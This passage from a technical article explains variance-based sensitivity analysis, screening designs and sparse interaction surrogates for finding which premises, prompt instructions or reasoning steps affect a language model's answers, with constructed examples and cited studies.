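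The tester can also estimate the noise share and reverse the formulas to correct for it. To estimate the noise variance, the tester runs each mask twice and takes half the average squared difference between the two results. Dividing this by the measured variance gives the noise share. In the example, the corrected value for the notice is (0.81 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or about 0.67, which matches the true value. Kotlyarov and Prikhodko found that their correction removed much of the bias on test functions but made the estimates more variable.

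The formulas assume that the noise does not depend on the inputs. Sampled answers usually break this assumption, because an answer with a probability of 50% varies more from run to run than one with a probability of 90%. The formulas still hold for the indices of the average output for each mask, because they then depend only on the average noise variance.

Evidence about the size of this noise in reasoning tasks is indirect. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance in benchmark results to differences between whole repeat runs, but about a quarter remains unexplained after accounting for the task, question, system and amount of text generated. That quarter would include random changes in individual answers. If a second model grades the answers, its randomness adds to the noise, as *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) shows for scores of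 summaries.

### What a gap between the indices proves

An elementary effect is the change in output when the tester switches one unit while the others stay in one particular state. The rule in the bridge problem has an elementary effect of 4 when the wind reading is present and 0 when it is missing. For units that are either on or off, both indices depend only on these effects:

first-order index = p(1 − p) × (average elementary effect)² / V

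total-effect index = p(1 − p) × average of the squared elementary effects / V

Subtracting one from the other gives

gap = p(1 − p) × variance of the elementary effects / V

Apart from noise and sampling error, a gap between the two indices shows that the unit's effect depends on the state of the other units, so it takes part in at least one interaction. If there is no gap, its effect is the same in every context. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives the equivalent condition for inputs in general, which is that the indices are equal if and only if the output is a function of that input plus a function of the others. As with pairwise interactions, the result applies only to the chosen scale.

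The gap between a unit's total-effect and first-order indices does not identify which other units it interacts with. In the constructed example, one model is sound and the other matches its weather rules to the wrong readings. At p = 1/2, all four premises have a first-order index of 1/6 and a total-effect index of 1/3 in both models. Every premise therefore interacts with at least one other, but the gaps don't show whether the wind rule interacts with the wind reading. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) makes the same point about total-effect indices in general.

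The gaps still narrow the possibilities. A pair's interaction index cannot exceed the smaller of the two units' gaps, so a unit with no gap cannot be anyone's partner. In the bridge problem, only the rule and the wind reading have gaps, which means they must interact with each other. The full set of indices also reveals how many units a typical interaction involves:

average order of the interactions = sum of the gaps / (1 − sum of the first-order indices)

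This average weights each interaction by the variance it explains. It is 2 for the sound and faulty models. For the majority, the gaps add up to 3/4 and the first-order indices leave 1/4 of the variance unexplained, so the average is (3/4)/(1/4) = 3.

To find which premises interact, the tester has to estimate interaction indices. One direct way is to take two columns from table B instead of one, which measures the share of the variance due to the two units and their interaction. Subtracting both first-order indices leaves the interaction index. For the wind rule and the wind reading, this index would be 1/6 in the sound model and 0 in the faulty one. This method requires another N runs for every pair, and 20 premises have 190 pairs. At p = 1/2, the tester can also get the same shares from squared Fourier coefficients.

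### The keep probability

Sobol indices depend on both the model and the masks the tester chose. Changing the keep probability changes the indices even if the model stays the same, as these constructed pairs show.

| Pattern | Share | p = 20% | p = 50% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Each premise alone | 17% | 33% | 44% |
| | Interaction | 67% | 33% | 11% |
| Redundancy | Each premise alone | 44% | 33% | 17% |
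| | Interaction | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| Exclusive-or | Each premise alone | 26% | 0% | 26% |
| | Interaction | 47% | 100% | 47% |

When most premises are present, a conjunction looks nearly additive because the tester seldom removes both of its parts. The effect of a redundancy is then mostly interaction, because removing one premise matters only in the rare cases when the other is also missing. Running the analysis at both 20% and 80% inclusion therefore distinguishes conjunction from redundancy, which a single analysis at 50% cannot do.

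Facts that appear many times are harder to detect. If an input contains k copies of a fact and any one is enough, the answer changes only when a mask removes them all:

share of masks that remove every copy = (1 − p)^k

At p = 1/2, one mask in 32 removes all the copies when there are five, and one in 1,024 when there are ten. A sample of 500 masks has about a 61% chance of never removing all ten copies. If nothing else affects the answer, the output never varies in such a sample, so V is 0 and the indices are undefined.

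When other premises do affect the answer, they can hide the repeated fact's effect. Suppose one fact appears five times and another appears once, and the two have equal effects: each adds 1 to the log-odds as long as at least one copy remains. With a keep probability of p = 50%, the five copies account for 11% of the variance and the single fact for 89%. With p = 20%, the five copies account for 58%. But a low keep probability makes large conjunctions hard to find. At p = 20%, a mask keeps all five parts of a five-premise conjunction in only one of every 3,125 runs on average.

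A tester who knows where the copies are can avoid this problem by switching them as one unit. Saltelli and colleagues list the ability to treat a group of inputs as a single input as a desirable property of a sensitivity method. If the tester doesn't know where the copies are, it is safer to use several keep probabilities and report them with the results.

Fel and colleagues found that the choice matters in practice. They used total-effect indices to rank the words in film reviews for two sentiment classifiers, a version of BERT and an older type of network. They then deleted up to 20 of the highest-ranked words per sentence and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell, with a lower result meaning a faster fall and a better ranking. For BERT, leave-one-out scored 0.531 and the total-effect index 0.662, or 0.598 with the added sign. Fel and colleagues attribute the index's worse results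 to the masks, which removed half the words on average and often deleted the ones that supported the classification. When they removed only about 5% of the words, the result improved to 0.527.

The total-effect index did much better on images. On a similar test for one classifier, where lower is better, it scored 0.121, compared with 0.350 for hiding one region at a time. The results for reviews don't show that joint effects are unimportant in text, because sentiment classification may depend mostly on individual words, and the test measures how well a ranking predicts the effects of deletion, not whether it identifies interactions.

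### Dependent units and Shapley effects

The decomposition requires the switches to be independent, but the contents of the premises can be related. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that documents retrieved for the same question are independent, because their contents tend to overlap. But a tester can still toss a separate coin to decide whether to include each document. The overlap then appears as an interaction in the model's output, as it does for the police notice and the radio bulletin. Razavi and colleagues likewise distinguish correlation, a relationship among the inputs, from interaction, which concerns their effect on the output.

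The steps are not independent when the tester rules out some masks. For example, the fifth step of a calculation may make no sense without the fourth, so the tester always keeps or removes the two together. Suppose the model uses only step four. Because both steps are always in the same state, the state of either one determines the answer, and both have a first-order index of 100%. But fixing one step also fixes the other, so no variation remains and both total-effect indices are 0. The first-order indices add up to 200%, and each is larger than the same step's total-effect index, which should include it.

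Mathematicians have extended the decomposition to such cases, but it may no longer be unique. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, give an explicit method for inputs with a limited number of values, including on/off units. They prove that the decomposition is unique if every combination of values can occur. If some combinations never occur, several decompositions can fit the same outputs, and of these they favour the simplest. In the example, the outputs fit equally well whether the whole effect is assigned to step four, assigned to step five or split between them.

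Shapley effects are one way to handle dependence between units. They are based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The tester adds the units one by one in some order and records how much more of the variance each new unit explains. A unit's Shapley effect is its average contribution over all possible orders. The effects are never negative and add up to 100%, even if the units are dependent. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) compares them with Sobol indices, which are difficult to interpret when units are dependent.

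When the units are independent, a unit's Shapley effect equals its first-order index plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains. In the bridge problem, the Shapley effect is 22% + 11% = 33% for the rule, 61% for the wind reading and 6% for the queue report.

Because a Shapley effect adds everything into one number, it does not reveal on its own whether the premises interact. Both premises have a Shapley effect of 50% in the conjunction, the redundancy and the exclusive-or. Shapley effects can also give credit to a unit that the model never uses. In the example of the two steps, each gets 50%, although the model ignores step five. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) treats this as a defect and proposes a different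 measure. The defect is serious for an auditor who wants to know what a model depends on. Switching the two steps as a single unit would avoid the false credit but would not separate them.

### Uses on language models

No published study appears to have calculated Sobol indices for the premises given to a language model or for the steps of its written reasoning. Fel and colleagues used the closest method in their work on film reviews, but that work concerns single words and two classifiers from 2021 or earlier. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes COCKATIEL, which estimates total-effect indices for concepts represented inside a language model.

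Other researchers have divided the variance in language models' answers by source without removing premises. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh asked six models to answer survey questions and measured how much of the variation came from choices such as the persona and the wording. Their measure, η², is the same as the first-order index. *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (2025) separates the variance due to what the user wants from the variance due to phrasing and the model's uncertainty.

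Studies that examine parts of a prompt or a chain of reasoning have used different quantities. *SalaMAnder* (2025) calculates Shapley values for mathematical expressions in written reasoning, which divide up the model's output rather than its variance. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures interactions among prompt words in 50 open models to study why small wording changes affect the answer.

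In June 2026 Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, adapted the total-effect index to components inside two small models, GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Their method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, treats each part as a component and changes its output in two ways. One replaces the output with what the same component produced for a similar prompt, and the other sets it to zero. For each change, they calculate

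index = average of (original score − changed score)² / (2 × variance of the original scores)

The score is the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, and the averages are taken over 500 pairs of prompts for each task. The formula has the same form as Jansen's, with the replacement in place of the swapped column. An index computed by setting a component to zero is not strictly a share of variance, because zeroing does not draw a new value from the component's usual range. Guo and colleagues discard any component with an estimate above 1, since a true share cannot exceed 1.

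On questions about facts, replacing the output of GPT-2's first feed-forward component did 2.3 times as much damage by this measure as setting it to zero. The new method ranked this component first out of 24, while three standard methods ranked it between 9th and 13th. Guo and colleagues tested the new ranking by keeping only its top two components and setting the other 22 to zero at once. GPT-2 still answered correctly 70% of the time, compared with 57% when they chose the two components by the effect of zeroing each one alone.

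The method computes two indices for each component, and the difference between them shows whether wrong or missing content does more harm. It does not produce results for pairs of components, so it cannot identify which components interact.

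## Screening designs for many premises

Estimating Sobol indices for 20 premises can take more than 11,000 runs. Screening is a first stage that uses fewer runs to separate the premises worth studying further from those that seem to have little effect. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, note that usually only a few of a model's inputs matter. After screening, analysts hold the other inputs constant and study the important ones with methods that need more runs. But if the screening test misses redundancy, the tester could wrongly discard both the police notice and the radio bulletin.

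### The additivity check

The cheapest warning sign is the one extra run with every unit removed. The tester compares the total change in the output with the sum of the leave-one-out scores:

gap = v(N) − v(∅) − sum of the leave-one-out scores

If the units are additive, the gap is zero. With two units, A and B, writing out the scores gives

gap = v(both) − v(neither) − [v(both) − v(B only)] − [v(both) − v(A only)]

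gap = −[v(both) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)]

The expression in the last pair of brackets is the interaction, so the gap is the negative of the interaction. For the police notice and the radio bulletin, the interaction is −1 and the gap is 1. For the wind rule and the wind reading, the interaction is 1 and the gap is −1.

With more units, the gap adds up all the interactions, counting each pairwise interaction once, each third-order interaction twice, each fourth-order interaction three times, and so on. Positive and negative interactions can therefore cancel. In a constructed example, the log-odds of "closed" start at 0. They rise by 1 if the wind rule and the wind reading are both intact, and by another 1 if at least one of the police notice and the radio bulletin is intact. The total change is 2. The leave-one-out scores are 1 each for the wind rule and the wind reading and 0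 each for the notice and the bulletin. These also add up to 2, so the gap is zero because the positive interaction in the first pair cancels the negative one in the second.

Noise affects the gap more than it affects a single leave-one-out score, because every score uses the output for the intact input, and an error in that output is multiplied by n − 1. With ten premises and one run per mask, the standard deviation of the gap is 9.6 times that of a single run. Averaging nine runs of the intact input reduces the ratio to 4.5 but takes 20 runs in total instead of 12.

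### Total-order finite-change indices

Comparing two scores for each unit would have exposed the interactions that cancelled in this example. *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) explains how to do this with Borgonovo's finite-change indices. The analyst chooses a starting input and a final input, then divides the change in output between them into contributions from single factors and from combinations of factors. Each factor has two indices:

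- The first-order index is the change when only that factor moves from its starting value to its final value.
- The total-order index is the sum of all the contributions that involve that factor, alone or in combination.

Computing every contribution separately would require 2^n runs, but Borgonovo proved that the total-order index of factor i can be found by subtraction. If every factor except i moves to its final value, the output includes all the contributions that do not involve i. Subtracting this output from the final output leaves the sum of the contributions that do involve i, which is its total-order index.

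For premises, the natural starting input has none of them and the final input has them all. The first-order index is then the add-one score and the total-order index is the leave-one-out score, so

interaction index of i = leave-one-out score of i − add-one score of i

This takes two one-at-a-time tests, or 2(n + 1) runs for n premises, so ten premises need 22 runs. In the example where the gap was zero, the interaction index is 1 for the wind rule and the wind reading, and −1 for the notice and the bulletin. These indices differ from the total-effect indices of variance-based analysis, which average over many masks instead of comparing two inputs.

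*A Methodology for Determining Interactions* applies the method to a nuclear reactor model that estimates how often a large loss of coolant would damage the core. The model has 45 inputs: the frequency of the initial accident and the probabilities of 44 other events. Moving each input from a low estimate to a high one took 92 runs, whereas testing every combination would have taken about 35 trillion. Damage usually requires several failures together, so interactions dominated the results. The unavailability of a deep-well pump had a total-order index about 80,000 times its first-order index. It ranked 13th by its effect alone and second when interactions were included. Across all the inputs, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

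According to the study, interactions can cancel within a factor's index, but the method is sure to detect them if the model is monotonic, meaning that raising an input never reverses the direction of its effect. The two-out-of-three majority is a counterexample. Adding a wind reading never makes the answer "closed" less likely, yet every add-one and leave-one-out score is 0, so every interaction index is also 0. The additivity check detects this pattern because the total change is 1.

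Even together, the two checks can miss an interaction. Suppose the log-odds are 0, 1, 1, 3 and 4 when zero, one, two, three and four premises are intact, whichever premises they are. Every add-one and leave-one-out score is 1, and the total change is 4, exactly as if the effects were additive. But with two premises intact, the log-odds are 1 instead of the expected 2, so detecting the interaction requires a mask that leaves two premises intact.

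### Morris's method

Max Morris proposed a way to reach such masks in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, which appeared in 1991. His method repeats one-at-a-time testing from many random starting points. It doesn't assume that only a few inputs matter or that their effects always have the same direction. For premises, it works as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each premise to choose a random starting mask, and run the model.
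2. Put the premises in random order. Switch the first one on if it was off, or off if it was on, and run the model again.
3. Leave that premise in its new state and switch the next one. Continue until every premise has been switched once.
4. After each switch, record the elementary effect, always subtracting the output without the premise from the output with it.
5. Repeat the whole procedure from new starting masks.

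One path through n premises takes n + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect for each premise, so r paths take r(n + 1) runs. The table shows two possible paths for the constructed bridge problem.

| Path | Switch | Premises intact afterwards | Log-odds | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | wind | −2 | |
| | rule on | rule, wind | 2 | rule: 4 |
| | queue on | rule, wind, queue | 3 | queue: 1 |
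| | wind off | rule, queue | −2 | wind: 5 |
| 2 | start | rule | −3 | |
| | rule off | none | −3 | rule: 0 |
| | wind on | wind | −2 | wind: 1 |
| | queue on | wind, queue | −1 | queue: 1 |

For each premise, the tester then calculates the mean of its elementary effects, the mean of their absolute values, and their standard deviation, or spread. In these two paths, the mean and spread are 2 and 2 for the rule, 3 and 2 for the wind reading, and 1 and 0 for the queue report.

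In most applications, a large spread in an input's effects can come from either interactions or nonlinearity. For example, raising the temperature from 20 to 30 degrees may have a different effect from raising it from 80 to 90, even if temperature doesn't interact with any other input. *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) notes that Morris said his method could not separate such nonlinearity from interactions.

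On/off units remove the ambiguity because they can change in only one way, from off to on. If a unit takes part in no interaction, the output is the sum of a part that depends only on that unit and a part that depends only on the others. Switching the unit on then changes the output by the same amount in every context. Without noise, the spread of these changes is therefore zero, and any spread above zero means that the unit interacts with at least one other.

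The mean effect alone is not enough, as the exclusive-or shows. Each report has an effect of 1 when the other is missing and −1 when the other is present. Both contexts are equally likely, so the mean effect is 0 even though each report changes the output.

| Constructed pattern | Mean | Mean absolute value | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive premise with an effect of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conjunction of two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
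| Redundancy of two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exclusive-or of two | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Morris originally used the mean and spread of each input's effects. Later researchers added the mean absolute value because, as *The Uranie platform* (2018) explains, positive and negative effects can cancel and leave an important input with a low mean.

Published rules for interpreting the spread do not carry over to premises. *Time-varying sensitivity analysis for mixing in chaotic flows* (2025) divides the spread by the mean absolute value. It treats a ratio of 1 or more as a sign of strong interactions or of effects that change direction, and a ratio from 0.1 to 1 as a sign of an effect that is monotonic or almost monotonic. A conjunction of three premises has a ratio of about 1.7, even though adding a premise never lowers the output.

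Iooss and Lemaître cite a recommendation of 4 to 10 paths. They used five paths, or 45 runs, on a flood model with eight inputs and found that three inputs had no influence on either of the model's two outputs. The spreads were small compared with the mean absolute values for the height of the overflow, but several were about as large as the mean absolute values for the cost of the flood defences, which jumps when a flood occurs. As with log-odds and probabilities, the choice of output affected how much interaction the test could find.

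A few paths are enough for simple redundancies but not for facts that appear many times. The police notice has an effect only when the radio bulletin is missing, which happens in half the contexts, so five paths have a 3% chance of missing the effect. If a fact appears five times, each copy has an effect only when the other four are missing. Ten paths then have a 52% chance of giving any particular copy a score of 0.

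As with the total-effect index, noise in the model's answers can look like an interaction. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of s, the elementary effects of a premise the model ignores will have a standard deviation of about 1.4s and a mean absolute value of about 1.1s. Discarding any elementary effect that depends on an unreadable answer would also keep that answer from counting as a changed one. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) used a similar rule when it applied Morris's method to a simulator of human physiology, keeping an elementary effect only if both of its runs had passed the study's checks. It tested seven inputs with 20 paths, or 160 runs for each condition.

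Ten paths through 20 premises take 210 runs. The results are less precise than Sobol indices, and *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* calls them semi-quantitative. The spread also doesn't identify which units interact, but the tester can check which units were masked when each effect was measured. If the wind rule has an effect only when the wind reading is intact, the rule and the reading are the obvious pair to test jointly next.

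### Fractional factorial designs and aliasing

A full factorial design runs every mask, while a fractional factorial design runs a planned selection of them. Running fewer masks leads to aliasing, in which two effects always vary together and can't be told apart. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives an extreme case with four runs of a chemical process. Two use a temperature of 250 degrees with 1.0% catalyst, and two use 200 degrees with 1.5% catalyst. Since the temperature and the catalyst always change together, it's impossible to determine from these runs which one affected the yield.

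Aliasing is harder to notice when the design looks balanced. A half-fraction of three premises uses four of the eight masks, such as the full input and each premise alone. Each premise is intact in two runs and missing in two. Its main effect is the average output with the premise minus the average output without it. These are the four runs for the bridge:

| Premises intact | Queue report | Rule and wind reading | Log-odds of "closed" |
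|---|---|---|---|
| rule, wind, queue | intact | same state | 3 |
| queue | intact | same state | −2 |
| rule | missing | different states | −3 |
| wind | missing | different states | −2 |

The estimated effect of the queue report is (3 − 2)/2 − (−3 − 2)/2 = 3, so it appears as important as the wind reading, whose estimate is also 3. Across all eight masks, however, the queue report adds only 1. The other 2 points come from the interaction between the rule and the wind reading. In the masks used for the estimate, those two premises are either both intact or both missing whenever the queue report is intact, and exactly one of them is intact whenever it is missing. The main effect of the queue report is therefore aliased with the interaction of the other two premises.

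*Confounding (also called aliasing)*, from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), derives the same result for any three factors. In this half-fraction, the main effect of each factor is aliased with the interaction between the other two. An analyst who interprets the estimates as main effects must assume that the interactions are small, an assumption NIST calls "sparsity of effects". This is a poor assumption for reasoning, since a rule is often useless without the fact it applies to.

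Running the other half of the design separates the effects, as NIST explains for a larger example. In the bridge example, the other four masks give the queue report an estimated effect of −1. The average of 3 and −1 is 1, the report's true main effect. Half the difference between them is 2, the number of points the interaction added to the first estimate.

Larger designs can avoid aliasing main effects with pairwise interactions. A quarter-fraction of six factors uses 16 of the 64 masks, and NIST notes that its main effects are aliased with third-order interactions instead. But some pairwise interactions are aliased with each other, so a tester might learn that one of two pairs of premises interacts without being able to tell which.

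### Group screening

When one run per premise is too many, a tester can add or remove premises in groups. Iooss and Lemaître list group screening and a related method, sequential bifurcation, as options when there are fewer runs than inputs. Sequential bifurcation divides the inputs into two groups, sets aside any group that has no effect, and keeps dividing the others. If only one of 64 premises matters, a tester can find it in 14 runs, compared with 65 for a leave-one-out test. The 14 runs are one with all the premises, one with none, and two for each of six rounds of halving.

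Opposite effects within a group can cancel. Suppose one premise raises the log-odds of "closed" by 3 and another in the same group, an exemption for certain lorries, lowers them by 3. Removing the group leaves the log-odds unchanged, so the tester discards two important premises. This cannot happen if all the effects have the same direction, but a tester seldom knows in advance whether they do.

The grouping also determines which redundancies the test can find. It detects the redundancy between the police notice and the radio bulletin only if both are in the same group. Halving that group can separate them, so that the whole group has an effect but neither half does. This comparison is the additivity check applied to groups, though a tester who expects one half to contain the cause might dismiss the result as noise. The next step should be to keep one half removed while searching the other.

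### Covering arrays

The pairwise covering arrays that Wan and Wang tested include every pair of settings. Stronger arrays include every combination of settings for any three inputs, or any larger number the tester chooses. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. Of the 36 possible combinations, 34 are valid, and nine are enough to include every valid pair.

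For premises, a pairwise array must include a run with both members of every pair intact, one with both missing, and one with each member intact while the other is missing. Six runs are enough for ten premises. The construction is simple:

1. Keep all ten premises in the first run.
2. List the ten ways to choose two of the remaining five runs, and give a different choice to each premise.
3. Keep each premise in its two chosen runs and remove it from the other three.

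Any two premises are both intact in the first run. Each premise is also intact in two of the other five runs, and no two premises share the same two runs, so each is intact in at least one run where the other is missing. Together, two premises use at most four of those five runs, so both are missing from at least one. The array needs five fewer runs than a leave-one-out test of the same premises. For larger problems, testers can generate arrays with programs such as ACTS and PICT.

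A covering array guarantees that each combination occurs, but it does not estimate effects. The last five runs in this example each keep only four premises, so if the answer changes, any of the six missing ones could be responsible. Six outputs are also too few to estimate ten separate effects, let alone 45 pairwise interactions. Covering arrays are therefore better suited to changes that should never affect the answer, such as typing errors, because any changed answer is then a failure worth investigating.

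In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) try to predict a model's accuracy under combinations of changes instead of only testing those combinations. They first run every test with one or two kinds of change to an image or text. If two changes act independently, accuracy under both should be the product of the accuracies under each alone, so 90% and 80% should give 72%. Where accuracy differs from that product, a statistical model trained on the results predicts accuracy under three or four changes. On four image tasks and one language task, the average prediction error was below 7%, with 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model under test.

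The method can miss an effect that appears only when at least three premises are changed together. For example, if a document states a fact in three places, removing one or two copies leaves the answer unchanged, so single and pairwise tests don't reveal that removing all three will change it.

### Screening prompt components with 21 runs

In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (May 2026) applied a screening design to a language model. Their method is for experiments in which every run must switch on the same number of factors. They chose 15 instructions that might help a model solve school arithmetic problems, such as "Think through this step by step", and put exactly three in each prompt. Each design used 21 of the 455 possible prompts.

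For each prompt, the researchers recorded the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 200 GSM8K problems. They chose the prompts with a computer search that swapped instructions until each instruction, and each pair of instructions, appeared about equally often. To set the balance between these two goals, they first ran a pilot add-one test on 50 problems, with no instructions and with each instruction alone. They then produced three designs, tuned on the assumption that three, four or five instructions had an effect, and compared them with six others.

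Instructions to define variables and set up equations lowered accuracy in all three tuned designs, as did instructions to organise the information in a table or list. In two of the designs, instructions to solve each part separately and to think step by step helped.

To check the results, Xie and colleagues combined the three lowest-ranked instructions from each design in one prompt and the three highest-ranked in another. They tested these prompts on new problems, where the model scored about 83% without any instructions. The low-ranked instructions reduced accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points for eight of the nine designs. The exception was the design tuned for three active instructions, which had fitted the original results best and used the setting that Xie and colleagues recommend as a default. The best high-ranked set raised accuracy by 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, so there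 was no clear evidence of an improvement.

Part of the difficulty is that every prompt uses three instructions, so adding one always means leaving out another. The estimates therefore compare the instructions with each other, not with an empty prompt, and an instruction can rank highly because it does less harm than the rest.

The analysis also assumes that each instruction adds a fixed amount to accuracy. If two instructions interact, the interaction effect is mixed into the estimates for individual instructions. Fitting 15 effects to 21 results leaves only six degrees of freedom for checking this assumption (the paper reports ten). Xie and colleagues acknowledge that prompt instructions can interact and that their method alone does not solve this problem.

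The design could not have measured most of the interactions anyway. Fifteen instructions form 105 pairs, and a prompt with three instructions contains three pairs. The 21 prompts therefore cover at most 63 pairs, leaving at least 42 that never appear in any prompt. Covering every pair once would take 35 prompts, and 35 results would still be too few to estimate 105 separate interactions.

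## Finding interactions from random masks

A tester who doesn't know which premises to pair can run the model on many random masks, fit a simple formula to the outputs and look for interactions in the formula. Researchers call this formula a surrogate because they use it in place of the model to predict the output for other masks. A surrogate can reveal an interaction only if it has a term for that interaction, and many popular surrogates have terms only for single units.

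### An additive surrogate

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, use an additive surrogate to find which sentences of a supplied text led a language model to write a particular statement. Their method has three steps:

1. Toss a coin for each sentence to decide whether to keep it, then record the log-odds of the model's original response.
2. Repeat with new random masks.
3. Fit the formula: log-odds ≈ baseline + sum of the weights of the intact sentences. Each sentence's weight is its score.

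They fit the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets small weights to exactly zero. If only a few sentences matter, LASSO can work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 masks were enough to identify the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer. Removing both sentences had about the same effect as adding up the effects of removing each one alone, so an additive formula suited this case.

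To show that few sentences usually matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal changed the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. This leave-one-out test could miss both copies of a repeated fact, because removing one leaves the other in place.

The surrogate handles a repeated fact better than leave-one-out does. In the constructed example of the police notice and the radio bulletin, the log-odds of "closed" are 5 with both sources, 4 with either one alone and −3 with neither. Leave-one-out therefore gives each source an effect of 1. If all four masks are equally common and the regression has no penalty, the surrogate gives each source a weight of 4, with a baseline of −1.5.

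| Premises intact | Actual log-odds | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| notice, bulletin | 5 | 6.5 |
| notice | 4 | 2.5 |
| bulletin | 4 | 2.5 |
| none | −3 | −1.5 |

Leave-one-out gave each premise a score of only 1. The surrogate shows that both matter, and it correctly predicts that removing both lowers the log-odds by 8. But it gives each premise a weight of 4, which hides the redundancy. It predicts that removing one premise lowers the log-odds by 4, but the actual drop is 1. The weights would also be 4 and 4 if the model needed both premises and its log-odds were −2 with only one.

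The weights shrink as the number of copies grows. If a fact appears five times and any one copy is enough, each copy matters only when the other four are missing, which is one context in 16. Its weight is then a sixteenth of the fact's effect, and LASSO may set all five weights to zero.

### Three ways to write an interaction

A surrogate with terms for groups of units can represent these patterns. Researchers commonly write these terms in one of three ways, which differ in how they treat units outside the group.

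A Möbius coefficient measures the interaction with every unit outside the group removed:

Möbius coefficient of S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every set T within S

Here |S| is the number of units in S. For a single unit, the coefficient is the add-one score. For two units, it is the pairwise interaction with everything else missing, which is +1 for a conjunction and −1 for a redundancy. The output for any mask equals v(∅) plus the coefficients of every group the mask leaves complete. Qin and colleagues give the example of "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, whose meaning depends on both words being present.

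The sign is harder to interpret for larger groups. If a fact appears three times, each copy has a coefficient of +1, each pair has −1, and the three together have +1. A positive third-order coefficient can therefore come from either a conjunction or a redundancy, and the tester needs the lower-order coefficients to tell which. Qin and colleagues also use OR terms, which count whenever at least one unit in the group is intact, so a single term is enough for a fact with any number of copies.

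A Fourier coefficient uses every mask equally:

Fourier coefficient of S = average of ±v over all masks

The sign is plus when an even number of the units in S are intact and minus when an odd number are. For a pair, the coefficient is a quarter of the average interaction over all states of the other units. When each unit is kept with probability 1/2, the squared coefficients give the variance shares.

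The Shapley interaction index also averages over the states of the other units, but it gives equal weight to each possible number of intact ones. With ten other units, the single context in which all ten are missing counts as much as the 252 contexts in which exactly five are intact. The index can be calculated from the Möbius coefficients:

Shapley interaction index of S = Σ (Möbius coefficient of T) / (|T| − |S| + 1), summed over every set T that contains S

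| Constructed pattern | Möbius | Fourier | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction of two | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Redundancy of two | −1 | −1/4 | −1 |
| Exclusive-or of two | −2 | −1/2 | −2 |
| Majority of three, each pair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority of three, all three | −2 | 1/4 | −2 |

The three measures disagree about the pairs in the majority because each pair's interaction changes sign depending on whether the third reading is present or missing. The Möbius coefficient covers only the case where it is missing, while the other two measures average the two cases, which cancel to zero.

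### Why Möbius estimates amplify noise

A Möbius coefficient for k units adds and subtracts 2^k outputs, so their errors accumulate. If the outputs have independent errors with standard deviation s, the coefficient's error has standard deviation s · 2^(k/2), which is 2s for a pair, 5.7s for five units and 32s for ten. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that an earlier method based on Möbius coefficients failed in practice for this reason, and they use Fourier coefficients instead.

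With ten units, a Fourier coefficient averages 1,024 outputs, so its error is only s/32. For a two-unit conjunction, the Fourier coefficient is 1/4 while the Möbius coefficient is 1, but the Fourier coefficient is still 16 times as large relative to its error. This comparison favors the Fourier coefficient because it uses more runs. The Möbius coefficient for a pair needs only four masks, and running each of them 256 times would give the same precision relative to its size. The advantage of the Fourier approach is that the same 1,024 runs measure all 45 pairs and every larger group.

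A tester can still report Möbius coefficients by converting them after fitting the surrogate:

Möbius coefficient of S = (−2)^|S| · Σ (Fourier coefficient of T), summed over every set T that contains S

The multiplication enlarges any remaining errors, but by then the surrogate has dropped most of the small coefficients, many of which are noise.

### SPEX

With 100 premises there are more than 10^30 Fourier coefficients, far too many to estimate one by one. SPEX, the method that Kang and colleagues published in February 2025, assumes that only a few of them are large and searches for those. In its main setting it works as follows:

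1. Draw eight random masks and combine them in every possible way to get 256 masks. In each combination, a unit is intact if an odd number of the chosen masks contain it.
2. Run the model on all 256. The outputs give 256 sums, each of which adds together all the Fourier coefficients that these masks cannot separate.
3. Choose a set of units, switch the state of each one in all 256 masks, and run the model again. Repeat this with other sets, which the method fixes in advance.
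4. Use the changes in the sums to identify the large coefficients.
5. Subtract each identified coefficient from every sum that includes it, then look for more.

The method does all this with three separate draws of eight masks.

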